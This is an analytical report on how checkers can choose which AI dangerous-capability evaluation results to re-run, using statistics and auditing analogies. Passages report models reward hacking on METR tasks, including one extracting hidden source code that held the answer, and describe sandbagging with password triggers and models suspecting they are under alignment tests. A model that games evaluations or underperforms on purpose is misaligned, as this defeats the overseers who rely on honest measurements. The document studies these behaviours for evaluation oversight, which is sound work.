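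*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise in evaluation scores. "Prediction noise" arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. "Data noise" arises because a test uses only some of the many possible questions, and some questions are harder than others. The total variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. Repeating a test on the same questions shows only the prediction noise. Averaging over many repeats can remove that noise but leaves the data noise unchanged.

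If the model always solves the same 46 hacking tasks and always fails the other 54, every re-run will return exactly 46%, which may reassure the checker. But re-running does not reduce the 5-point standard error at all, because a different set of 100 tasks might have contained 52 that the model could solve. If the model instead has a 46% chance of solving each task on each attempt, the re-runs will vary and their average will converge on the true rate.

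Most tests fall between these extremes. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models each answer half of the problems correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6 points if the analyst ignores that both answered the same questions. Averaging away the prediction noise reduces it to about 4 points, so about two thirds of the standard error would remain however many times the test was repeated.

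In the extreme case where the 5% fault rate applies and all the luck comes from the choice of tasks, a re-run is worth hardly more for the 46% result than for the 30% result. It could correct a wrong conclusion about 5% of the time for the 46% result and 4% for the 30% result. Reducing the other 20 percentage points of risk would require new tasks. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from critical thresholds, while models close to or beyond a threshold might also benefit from tests by other methods.

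The answer also depends on what the developer has promised. According to Wang, prediction noise is the only noise that matters if people care about one specific set of questions, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public. If a framework requires stricter safeguards once a model passes half of a named list of tasks, repeating those tasks can settle whether the model has reached that threshold. If the framework refers to an ability, the tasks are only a sample of it, so repeating them may not settle the matter.

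A re-run can also cross the threshold by luck. If the model has a 46% chance of succeeding at each task, a flawless re-run has nearly a one in four chance of scoring 50% or more, which would not show that the developer made a mistake. The checker and the developer should therefore agree beforehand on how many times to repeat the evaluation and how to combine the results. If the first run gave 46% and the second 51%, the average is 48.5%, and neither of them should report only the 51%.

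### What the developer gains

A developer whose model reaches a threshold may have to delay the release, spend more on security or accept filters that turn away harmless requests. If the model scores just below the threshold, the developer avoids all this. This incentive can affect the results even if nobody invents a number. Suppose the developer's team gets 52%, which is above the threshold, and suspects a bug in the scoring program. The team finds one, fixes it, runs the test again and gets 49%, which is below the threshold. Fixing the bug was right. But if the first run had given 49%, the team would probably not have looked for bugs, including any that had lowered the score. Over many tests, this habit would leave too many scores just below the threshold and too few just above it.

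Evidence on whether people behave like this comes mainly from other fields, where researchers have far more results to study. The most useful study for a checker is a field experiment in Gujarat, India, because it included independent repeat measurements.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The board can fine a factory or close it, and an auditor who files false reports can lose certification. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

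For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board for two years and included all 473 factories subject to the audits in two industrial regions. They left about half under the old system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

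Towards the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know that this might happen. (Duflo and colleagues gave priority to factories whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the sample was not purely random.) The legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of the factories as within the limit, including 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself.

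Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in the narrow band, and 59% were above the limit. This is evidence against two innocent explanations for the cluster. Factories might have cleaned their chimney gas just enough to comply, because cleaning costs money, or the board might have set the limit at a level that most factories could barely meet. In both cases, the repeat measurements would have clustered in the same place.

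Repeating the measurements in the narrow band would often have found a factory over the limit. Of all the factories, 73% had an auditor's reading in the band and 59% had a repeat reading above the limit, so at least 32% had both. That means at least 44% of the readings just below the limit came from factories that exceeded it when the colleges measured them. Some of those readings may have been honest, since emissions vary from day to day, but few checkers could hope for a higher rate.

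The repeat measurements also included more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just within the limit than to measure properly and document a very low one. If so, the false readings made some factories look dirtier than they were and others cleaner.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements showed it. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining it can't fully explain the change. The factories responded by polluting less, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Even so, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings under the new system were in the narrow band, against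 14% of the repeat readings. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the repeat measurements, because every factory in the new system got all the changes together.

Teachers in New York had much less to gain than auditors in Gujarat, who had a financial reason to please their clients, but the teachers' marks also clustered just above the pass marks. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million results from the Regents exams, which students in New York City need to pass to finish high school. Teachers marked the papers in their own schools, and the main pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and compared it with the actual number of scores close to them. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would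 otherwise have fallen just short, which was about 6% of all the exams.

School ratings and performance pay did not explain the pattern. Dee and colleagues think teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. A researcher who believes a model is safe could be tempted in the same way.

The marking rules made this manipulation easier. Teachers had to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but not if they scored 65 or 66. When the state stopped schools from re-marking papers just below the pass marks in 2011, the manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools began marking the papers at central sites. A developer who double-checks only the scores that cross a threshold follows much the same rule as the New York schools. A checker can look for this in the test logs by comparing how often the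 developer repeated tests that scored just above the threshold and just below it.

### Why a cluster doesn't convict any one result

Corporate earnings are a harder case. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found that unusually few companies report a small loss and unusually many report a small profit. They concluded that managers adjust the accounts to stay above zero.

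Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, tested this by looking at discretionary accruals, the part of reported earnings that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills. If managers were using these estimates to turn small losses into small profits, companies with small profits should have had higher discretionary accruals than those with small losses, but the two groups looked alike. The researchers admit that their measure may have been too weak to detect the adjustments. They also list other possible causes of the gap. For example, managers may cut costs or work harder to earn a real profit, and stock exchanges may prefer to list profitable companies.

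Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, report that the gap disappeared in the United States soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. They argue that both the gap and its disappearance can be explained without the innocent explanations. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) point to earlier evidence that the size of the gap varies with the costs and benefits of reaching zero. By 2017 they considered managed earnings "the most simple and complete explanation for the body of evidence", as quoted by Chardonnes et al. (2022) in *Disappearance of the zero earnings discontinuity*.

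Even if Burgstahler and Chuk are right, a small profit doesn't show that a particular company adjusted its accounts. Many companies really do earn small profits, just as some factories in Gujarat really did emit slightly less than the limit. A cluster shows that a group contains too many results of one kind, but finding out which of them are false requires repeating the measurements.

AI test scores can also cluster just below a threshold for innocent reasons. Models improve with each release, so many scores will pass through that range. Developers also tend to replace a test with a harder one once models pass it, which leaves a disproportionate number of scores below thresholds in the system cards. And a developer might deliberately keep a model below a threshold, for instance by leaving dangerous biology papers out of its training data, in which case a score just below the threshold would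 be correct.

A single system card has too few scores to show a cluster. Suppose eight of its scores fall close to a threshold, six just below and two just above. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this favourable to the developer would occur about 14% of the time. A checker would therefore need results from many models, preferably from several developers. It could then apply the earnings research's idea about costs and benefits by comparing thresholds that trigger expensive safeguards with thresholds that trigger nothing. If scores cluster only below the expensive ones, innocent explanations become much less convincing.

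### When distance from the threshold misleads

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, includes three scores that a checker would re-run first if they ranked results only by closeness to a threshold.

The first is from a set of 45 difficult software problems. The model solved 21, and the threshold was more than half, averaged over ten trials. Two more would have put it over the threshold, but that would have changed little, because the threshold was an early checkpoint for ASL-3, a security level that already applied to the model. Mowshowitz described the decision to keep Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 as "non-trivial", but the difficult part was deciding whether it needed the next level up.

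On an internal set of AI research tasks, the model scored 0.604, just over the threshold of 0.6. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the capability that would have counted. It argued that the automated tests covered only short tasks, and it relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the whole job. Because Anthropic had already set the score aside, a re-run that returned 0.596 would not have changed its conclusion. The survey deserves more attention, because even if the 18 had been randomly sampled from such employees, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to about 15% of the whole group believing that the model could do the job.

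The third score is from a trial in which experts with PhDs wrote the laboratory steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on average as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had stated in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. The group with the model averaged 0.668, so the internet-only group must have averaged about 0.339. If the internet-only group had averaged just half a percentage point lower, the ratio would have reached 2.

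That trial is the strongest candidate for a re-run, but it is also by far the hardest to repeat. The checker would have to recruit two new groups of experts and give them four days each. With small groups, the new ratio could easily be 1.7 or 2.3 by chance. Anthropic also called this threshold highly conservative and warned that written protocols may not reliably show what people can do in a laboratory, so even a ratio of 2.1 might not have changed the safeguards.

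Many recent thresholds have no number, so a score can't be a certain number of points below them. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on the overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the higher threshold for autonomy in words, as AI able to replace large teams of leading researchers or make their work far faster.

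A review published by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.1 and the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons depended mostly on how the model had failed in sessions with human testers. Its weaknesses included a lack of strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Three weeks after publishing the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 below the same threshold, partly because it had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

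A checker can still ask how close such a decision was. If the developer names four disqualifying weaknesses, the checker can ask whether each would have been enough on its own, and which of them the testers disagreed about most. It could then give the records of the test sessions to other experts without telling them what the developer had concluded. This is strictly a review rather than a re-run, but it serves the same purpose. Hedged wording such as "with some uncertainty" also suggests that a decision was close, but careful developers will hedge more often than careless ones, and it would be unfortunate if checkers penalized them for it.

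Developers also sometimes add safeguards as a precaution before they know a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant biological threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards after preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A developer that adds safeguards this early gains little from a score just below the formal threshold.

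The checker should measure a result's distance from the score at which the developer acts. Suppose the developer adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a true rate of 50%, which in practice means at any score of 40% or more. A result of 46% would already have led to safeguards, so the checker should re-run a result of 38% instead.

The most serious objection is that too little elicitation can put a score far below the threshold even when the test has no errors. One of the biology thresholds for Opus 4.5 required a "well-elicited" model to match humans on all four parts of a test called LAB-Bench. The model beat the human score on three parts but fell short on the fourth, which involves reading scientific figures, even with a tool for zooming in on parts of an image. Anthropic notes that it did not give the model search or bioinformatics tools in this test, and nobody can tell from the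 score alone how much they would have helped.

A developer who wanted a low score would find weak elicitation safer than reporting a false number, and the score would not need to be just below the threshold. Duflo and colleagues suspect that auditors in Gujarat chose figures close to the limit partly because very low ones would have attracted more attention from the regulator. If checkers always start with results just below the threshold, a developer who wants a low score is safer aiming well below it.

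A re-run would repeat any weak elicitation in the original evaluation, so the checker has to look at how much the score rose with more elicitation effort. The developer's records may show what the model scored with one attempt per task and with ten, or before and after the team improved the prompts. If extra attempts or better prompts raised a model's score from 18% to 30%, and it was still rising when the developer stopped, that model may be closer to the threshold than one whose score levelled off at 44%.

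## Which unusual scores deserve a re-run?

A score can be far below every threshold and still look wrong. If a model writes complex software but fails a beginner's hacking test, it may be bad at hacking, or its tools may have crashed halfway through. A checker can't tell which from the scores alone, but the mismatch is a reason to re-run the test.

To use that reason consistently, the checker has to write down what score it expected and measure how far the reported score is from it. Without a written prediction, almost any score can seem odd in hindsight, and the checker may pick whichever ones fit its suspicions about the developer.

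### Building the prediction

The simplest way to predict a score is to extend the trend from earlier models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes half the time. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called the result "on-trend". But the range of uncertainty ran from 75 to 350 minutes, or from about half the estimate to about twice it, so only a very large departure from the trend would have stood out.

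A checker can also predict a score from related tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) leaves out one benchmark at a time, predicts its scores from the others and measures the error. A checker can use those errors to judge how large a gap between predicted and reported scores is normal for each benchmark.

If no closely related test exists, a general measure of ability may work instead. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines more than 42 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)* gives that version of Google's model 146 points. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025)* gives the version from a month earlier 142, with a 90% interval of 139 to 145. This uncertainty in the index carries over into any prediction based on it.

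*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares two ways of estimating general ability from a collection of scores. Observational scaling laws rely on the tendency of larger models to do better on most benchmarks. Latent factor models leave out size and treat each score as a mixture of shared abilities and an error specific to that benchmark. A checker looking for anomalies is looking for scores where this benchmark-specific error is unusually large.

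Whatever the method, the checker must leave the doubtful score out of the calculation, since a score that helps to set its own prediction will look more normal than it should. The checker then needs a scale for the gap, because ten points may be a lot on one test and ordinary on another. Statisticians use the standardised residual:

z = (reported score − predicted score) / s

Here s is the typical size of the method's past errors. The checker calculates it by taking the square root of the average squared error.

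On the invented biology test, the new model scored 54% and the previous one 58%. Among the developer's earlier models, those that scored five points higher on a general index scored about eight points higher on this test. The new model is five points ahead of the previous one on the index, so its predicted test score is 66%. If predictions made this way have typically been off by six points, z is (54 − 66)/6, or −2.

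When errors follow a bell curve, a correct result will be at least this far from its prediction, in either direction, about 5% of the time. If the checker estimated s from only four past errors, the figure is closer to 12%, so a checker can't judge precisely which scores are surprising from a developer's first few models.

### Scores that are too low

In a test of dangerous ability, a score well below the prediction is more worrying than one well above it, because it can leave a model with too few safeguards. A technical fault may have caused the low score. A full time-horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff often have to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If a developer misses a crash and counts the run as a failure, the score drops.

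Refusals can have the same effect. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may decline the test questions even if it knows the answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals compromised. A low budget can also hide what a model can do. The same document reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

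A case from 2024 shows how much a weak set-up can lower a score. Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, with results for several companies' models, and concluded that none did very well. On the "buffer overflow" tests, which require the model to exploit a flaw in how a program handles its memory, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Meta's set-up showed the model the program's source code and made it reply with a single answer, without writing out any reasoning.

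Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, let the model reason at length, gave it a debugger and other tools, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. GPT-4 Turbo now scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. On a second set of tests, "advanced memory corruption", the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

They also repeated the buffer overflow tests with Meta's original prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02. Even 20 attempts with that prompt brought it only to 0.20, so the reasoning and tools mattered far more than the extra tries. A checker who had simply re-run Meta's test would have confirmed the low score and been just as wrong about what the model could do. (The benchmark was also too easy in places. Some of the memory corruption problems had an unintended shortcut, and when Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.76 fell to 0.55.)

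When a score looks too low, the checker should read the records of failed attempts before re-running the evaluation, because crashes, refusals and missing tools usually show up there. The checks in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) were better suited to finding scores that were too high. For the hacking tests, Google examined at least one successful attempt in each environment that had any, and committed to examining a failed attempt only where there were no successful ones.

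Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to spot because a model that recognises a test may do badly in every re-run. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it understand that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn the ability. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are reassuring, but a model that suspects it is being tested for sandbagging has a reason not to sandbag.

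*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a contest between two teams of researchers. One team trained some models to underperform unless a condition was met, such as the prompt containing a password, and the other had to identify those models. In a trial round with five simple models, two of them sandbagging, the second team relied on prompts and transcripts and missed one of the two. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) says the project covered ten detection methods. A method that flags every low score would catch all sandbaggers, but it would also flag every model that scores low because it lacks the ability being tested.

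### Scores that are too high

A score above the prediction may mean that the model has improved, or that it had already seen the answers. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Re-running the same test would not help, because a model that has memorised the answers will give them again. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmarks to check whether scores on one of them became inflated after its release. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) suggests deleting, rewriting or disturbing parts of the test and checking whether the improvement remains.

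Models can also cheat during the test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, according to OpenAI. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of these successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate was about six hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three estimates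 robust.

So METR relied on a prediction. Based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That was a sensible use of the remaining evidence, but the trend alone can't show whether a model has jumped ahead of it, so the conclusion depended heavily on OpenAI's scores. A checker who could do only a few re-runs on GPT-5.6 Sol should have used some of them to check those scores.

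### Figures that don't fit together

A score can be unusual because it differs sharply from the same model's score on a related test. Suppose each earlier model's scores on two hacking tests were within five points of each other, but a new model gets 70% on one and 40% on the other. At least one of the new scores should be checked. A broken tool may have lowered the 40% score, or leaked answers may have raised the 70% score. The gap alone doesn't show which score is wrong, so the checker should compare the transcripts from both tests and, if they don't explain the gap, re-run the cheaper test first.

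Scores from repeated runs can also be too close together. How much they should vary depends on how many tasks the model solves in some runs and fails in others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With 99 such tasks and a 50% chance of success on each of the 33 mixed ones, the standard deviation of the score would be √(33 × 0.25)/99, or about three points, and the highest and lowest of five runs would typically be six or seven points apart.

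If a developer reports five runs with scores within half a point of each other, the developer should explain why they are so close. The software might have reused stored answers instead of querying the model again, or someone might have copied one run's score into the other rows. The cause could also be legitimate, such as a setting that makes the model's answers nearly deterministic. A reviewer should be able to find the cause in the run logs within minutes.

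Other figures are arithmetically impossible. On 200 questions, each worth one mark, a single run can produce 54.0% or 54.5% but not 54.3%. The developer may have averaged several runs or dropped some questions, and either would matter to anyone trying to repeat the test. In the Gemini card, Google describes a cyber benchmark of 50 challenges, but the totals in the results table (8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard) add up to 48. There is probably an ordinary explanation for the missing two, since Google said it dropped five challenges from another hacking test because they needed internet access. Adding up a table takes little time, so a checker can do it for all 40 results before choosing any re-runs.

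### When the method has changed

A score may depart from the trend because the developer measured it differently. The same Gemini card contains an example from the spring of 2025. Google had tested the model on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 corresponds to a good solution written by a human. The original score was about 0.15. On May 9, Google updated the card with a score of 0.73, explaining that it had recalculated the result "using METR's methodology".

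Most of the difference came from how Google combined the model's attempts. METR's method credits a model with the best of several runs, as a user could get by trying several times. Google's conclusion stayed the same, because even the higher score was below its internal alert threshold. But the updated card still said that the model achieved "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average, and still cited its poor median performance as evidence that it could not greatly speed up AI research. That argument wasn't necessarily wrong, since a median can stay low while the best run is good, but it left readers with two very different pictures of the same test. A checker would want to know which one the people approving the release had seen.

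Changes of method also remove the basis for a prediction. Google warned that it had improved its deception-related tests so much since Gemini 2.0 that the results were no longer comparable. Running the previous model with the new method solves this problem. For example, if the older model's 58% on the biology test came from the old method, and it gets only 47% with the new one, then the newer model's 54% is a seven-point improvement that the change of method had hidden. Similarly, when METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up.

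If the developer has not run such a comparison, the change itself is a reason to re-run the test, especially if the developer doesn't mention or explain it. A checker can find these changes by comparing how successive system cards describe the same test, including the number of attempts, the tools, the budget and the number of questions.

### The Chicago retests

Researchers have directly tested whether unusual scores are wrong more often, though in schools. Every spring, roughly 100,000 pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which helped decide which pupils had to attend summer school and which schools went on probation. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) developed an algorithm for finding classrooms where teachers or other staff had cheated, for instance by changing pupils' answers. In 2002 the head of the school system, Arne Duncan, invited them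 to try it.

The algorithm combined two kinds of evidence. It looked for classes whose scores had risen unusually fast since the previous year, and for suspicious patterns in the answers. To find such patterns, it first predicted each pupil's answer to each question from past scores and background. It then measured four things:

- how unlikely the most unusual block of identical answers was
- how strongly answers were correlated across the whole class
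- whether that correlation was concentrated in a few questions
- how often pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

The school system could afford to retest at most 120 classrooms, although Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 cheated each year. It retested 117, of which 76 were suspected of cheating. The other 41 were for comparison: 17 with large gains but ordinary answer patterns, and 24 drawn at random from the remaining classrooms. Three to four weeks after the original test, trained staff from the central office gave the pupils a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely.

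Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report the results in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year:

| Classrooms | Number | Reading: gain on original test | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain on original test | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
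| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random | 24 | 14.5* | −2.3* | 14.5* | −2.3* |

*Reading and maths combined, since each of these classrooms took only one part of the test.

On the retest, the most suspicious classrooms lost more than a year's progress in reading. Lower effort is unlikely to explain this, even though pupils knew the retest didn't count, because the randomly chosen classes didn't drop sharply. Scores that are unusually high partly by luck also tend to fall the next time, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of their gains.

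In maths, the two groups with large gains had improved by almost the same amount, 30.0 and 28.8 points. The gains alone could not distinguish the good teachers from the cheats, but the answer patterns did. This is a reason to give people checking AI tests the model's answer to each question as well as the total, because two equally surprising totals can come from very different patterns of answers.

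The retests also showed which patterns best predicted a drop in scores. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about ten points more than others, after adjusting for the other three measures. Identical blocks of answers predicted an extra loss of only about three points, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero, even though they look damning. Compared with classes below the top 10% on all four measures, classes in the top 1% on all four lost 21 points more, and those in the top 1% on three lost 11 points more.

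A checker could apply the best of these measures to AI by looking for a model that solves tasks most models fail and fails tasks most models solve. The checker should rank difficulty by other models' results, since tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for AI. Leaked answers to a few hard questions would produce this pattern, and clumsy sandbagging on easy ones might too. But nobody has shown that the measure works as well for models as it did for pupils.

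Some suspicions were wrong or overstated. Jacob and Levitt expected false alarms to be concentrated among classes with large genuine gains, because the algorithm counted large gains as suspicious. Even by their retest scores, the most suspicious classes had gained 19.3 points in maths over the previous year, compared with a city average of 16.9. The school system formally investigated only the 29 classrooms with the largest drops. Tips were also useful. The algorithm would not have selected any of the four classrooms retested because of tips, yet their reading scores fell by 6.8 points on the retest. Four classrooms are too few for firm conclusions, but an employee's remark that a score looked odd may likewise alert a checker to something the residuals don't show.

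### False alarms among 40 results

Chicago had thousands of classrooms to compare, but a checker with one system card has only 40 results. Even if all 40 are correct, a cut-off of two standardised residuals has about an 84% chance (1 − 0.9545⁴⁰) of producing at least one false alarm.

The table shows what different cut-offs would flag on average if four of the 40 scores were wrong, each by twice the typical prediction error (12 points in the biology example). These figures hold if the prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

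| Flag if z is beyond | Correct results flagged | Wrong results flagged | Wrong results missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| ±2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ±3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

At a cut-off of two, slightly more than half of the flagged results are wrong, so re-running them would be worthwhile. But if only one of the 40 results is wrong, that share drops to about 22%. The value of a flag depends on how common errors are, and a checker won't know that for a developer whose results nobody has re-run before.

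Looking for more signals produces more false alarms. A checker who applied three independent tests to every result, and flagged any result that failed at least one, would flag nearly five of the 36 correct results, compared with 1.6 using one test. The Chicago findings suggest giving priority to results with several signals. A low score deserves a re-run sooner if the test's method has changed and the score also disagrees with a related test.

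The residuals may not be independent either. If the general index overrates the new model, all 40 results will look too low. The checker should therefore look at the average residual first. If nearly every standardised residual is about −1, the predictions may be too high, or a fault in shared software may have lowered all the scores. Re-running one cheap test on the checker's own software would help to tell which, and would be a better start than investigating the lowest score.

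### Surprise in both directions

A checker who re-ran only the dangerous-ability scores that looked too low, out of concern for safety, would distort the record even if every result were correct. Scores that are low by luck tend to rise when the test is repeated, so correcting only those would push the average up. The developer could fairly complain that the checker had looked for errors in only one direction, much as developers may look for bugs only when a score crosses a threshold.

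Scores that are wrongly high also cause problems. If leaked answers inflate one model's biology score, its successor's correct score may look like a decline, and evaluators may waste a re-run on it. In tests of safeguards, a high score suggests that the safeguards work. But if a filter blocks 99.9% of attacks when its predecessor blocked 80%, the filter may be much better, or the attacks in the test may have been too weak.

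A score that matches its prediction is only weak evidence that the test was sound. In the table's example, one result in ten is wrong overall, compared with about one in 18 of those that pass at a cut-off of two. Smaller errors are harder to catch. An error that shifts the standardised residual by one would go unflagged about 84% of the time.

An error that affects old and new scores alike may not make any of them look unusual. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in a statistical step called regularization, which had affected its time-horizon measurements. A new measurement with the same mistake could still have fitted the trend.

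The most dangerous error may make a score look more normal. Suppose past models suggest that a new model will score 50% on a hacking test, but it is unexpectedly capable and could score 66%. A time limit cuts it off too early, and it scores 51%. With a typical prediction error of six points, the standardised residual is about 0.2. The developer's staff have no reason to look for a fault because they expected about this score, and a checker who re-runs only surprising scores will not re-run this one.

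## Why choose some results at random, and how many?

Choosing some results at random keeps every result open to checking, catches errors that nobody thought to look for, and lets the checker estimate how common errors are. These purposes require very different numbers of re-runs. Two or three may be enough to keep a developer careful but far too few to estimate an error rate.

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, has considered random selection for all three reasons. In 2015 its chairman, James Doty, asked whether some randomisation could "help us make better inferences about how pervasive audit deficiencies may be" (Whitehouse, 2015). Another board member, Jeanette Franzel, hoped to use it to learn about kinds of audit that inspectors had not focused on before, according to MACPA's *PCAOB contemplates more random inspections*. She also said random selection could improve audits by making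 inspections harder to predict, as CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported.

In 2019 the PCAOB still generally used risk to choose which of the largest firms' audits to inspect, so its sample was not random or representative (Center for Audit Quality, 2019). For 2021 it planned about as many inspections as before, with a much larger share chosen at random. It also varied the areas inspectors looked at, because firms had learned to anticipate the usual ones and might be neglecting others, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB 2021 inspections target pandemic concerns predictability*. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) adds that the regulator wanted more insight into the quality of firms' work. Today the PCAOB chooses most audits by risk and the rest at random, according to its *Basics of Inspections*. The PCAOB's experience may become directly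 relevant to AI, since Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar body to oversee AI auditors.

### Surprise without a draw

The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international auditing standard on fraud, requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability when they choose which procedures to perform, when, and how extensively. The stated reason is that people who know an auditor's usual procedures can more easily hide fraud. The standard applies to financial periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, American auditors should similarly vary their choice of procedures from year to year.

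An auditor who always counts stock at a company's main warehouse in December might turn up unannounced at a small one in March. Both standards also suggest looking at accounts that would normally be too small or too safe to test. But neither requires the auditor to choose at random, and the IAASB leaves the amount of unpredictability to the auditor's judgment.

A checker could surprise an AI developer in the same way if someone on the checker's team became curious about a test it had ignored for three years and re-ran it. The developer might well become more careful, but the checker could not say how likely that test, or any other, was to be picked. People who try to choose unpredictably also have habits, such as avoiding expensive tests, and a developer who has worked with the same checker for years may learn them.

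A checker samples to learn about a whole list of results from part of it. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* therefore says that every item should have an opportunity to be selected. It accepts "haphazard" as well as random selection, but a checker who wants to calculate an error rate needs a random draw, with each result's chance of selection fixed beforehand. The simplest draw gives every result the same chance, but unequal chances can also work if the checker knows them.

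Even when the choice is random, the developer may know it in advance. If the checker drew lots in January and told the developer which tests it would re-run in June, the developer would know exactly where to be careful.

### Why targeted checks can't give an error rate

Suppose a checker picks the four most suspicious results out of 40, re-runs them and finds two wrong. The checker chose those four because they looked wrong, so their 50% error rate is not a reliable estimate for all 40. The other 36 could contain no errors or 18 errors, and the four re-runs would have come out the same.

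For this reason, the PCAOB's *AS 1105* says that when an auditor selects items for a particular characteristic, such as being suspicious, unusual or particularly prone to risk, the findings "cannot be projected to the entire population".

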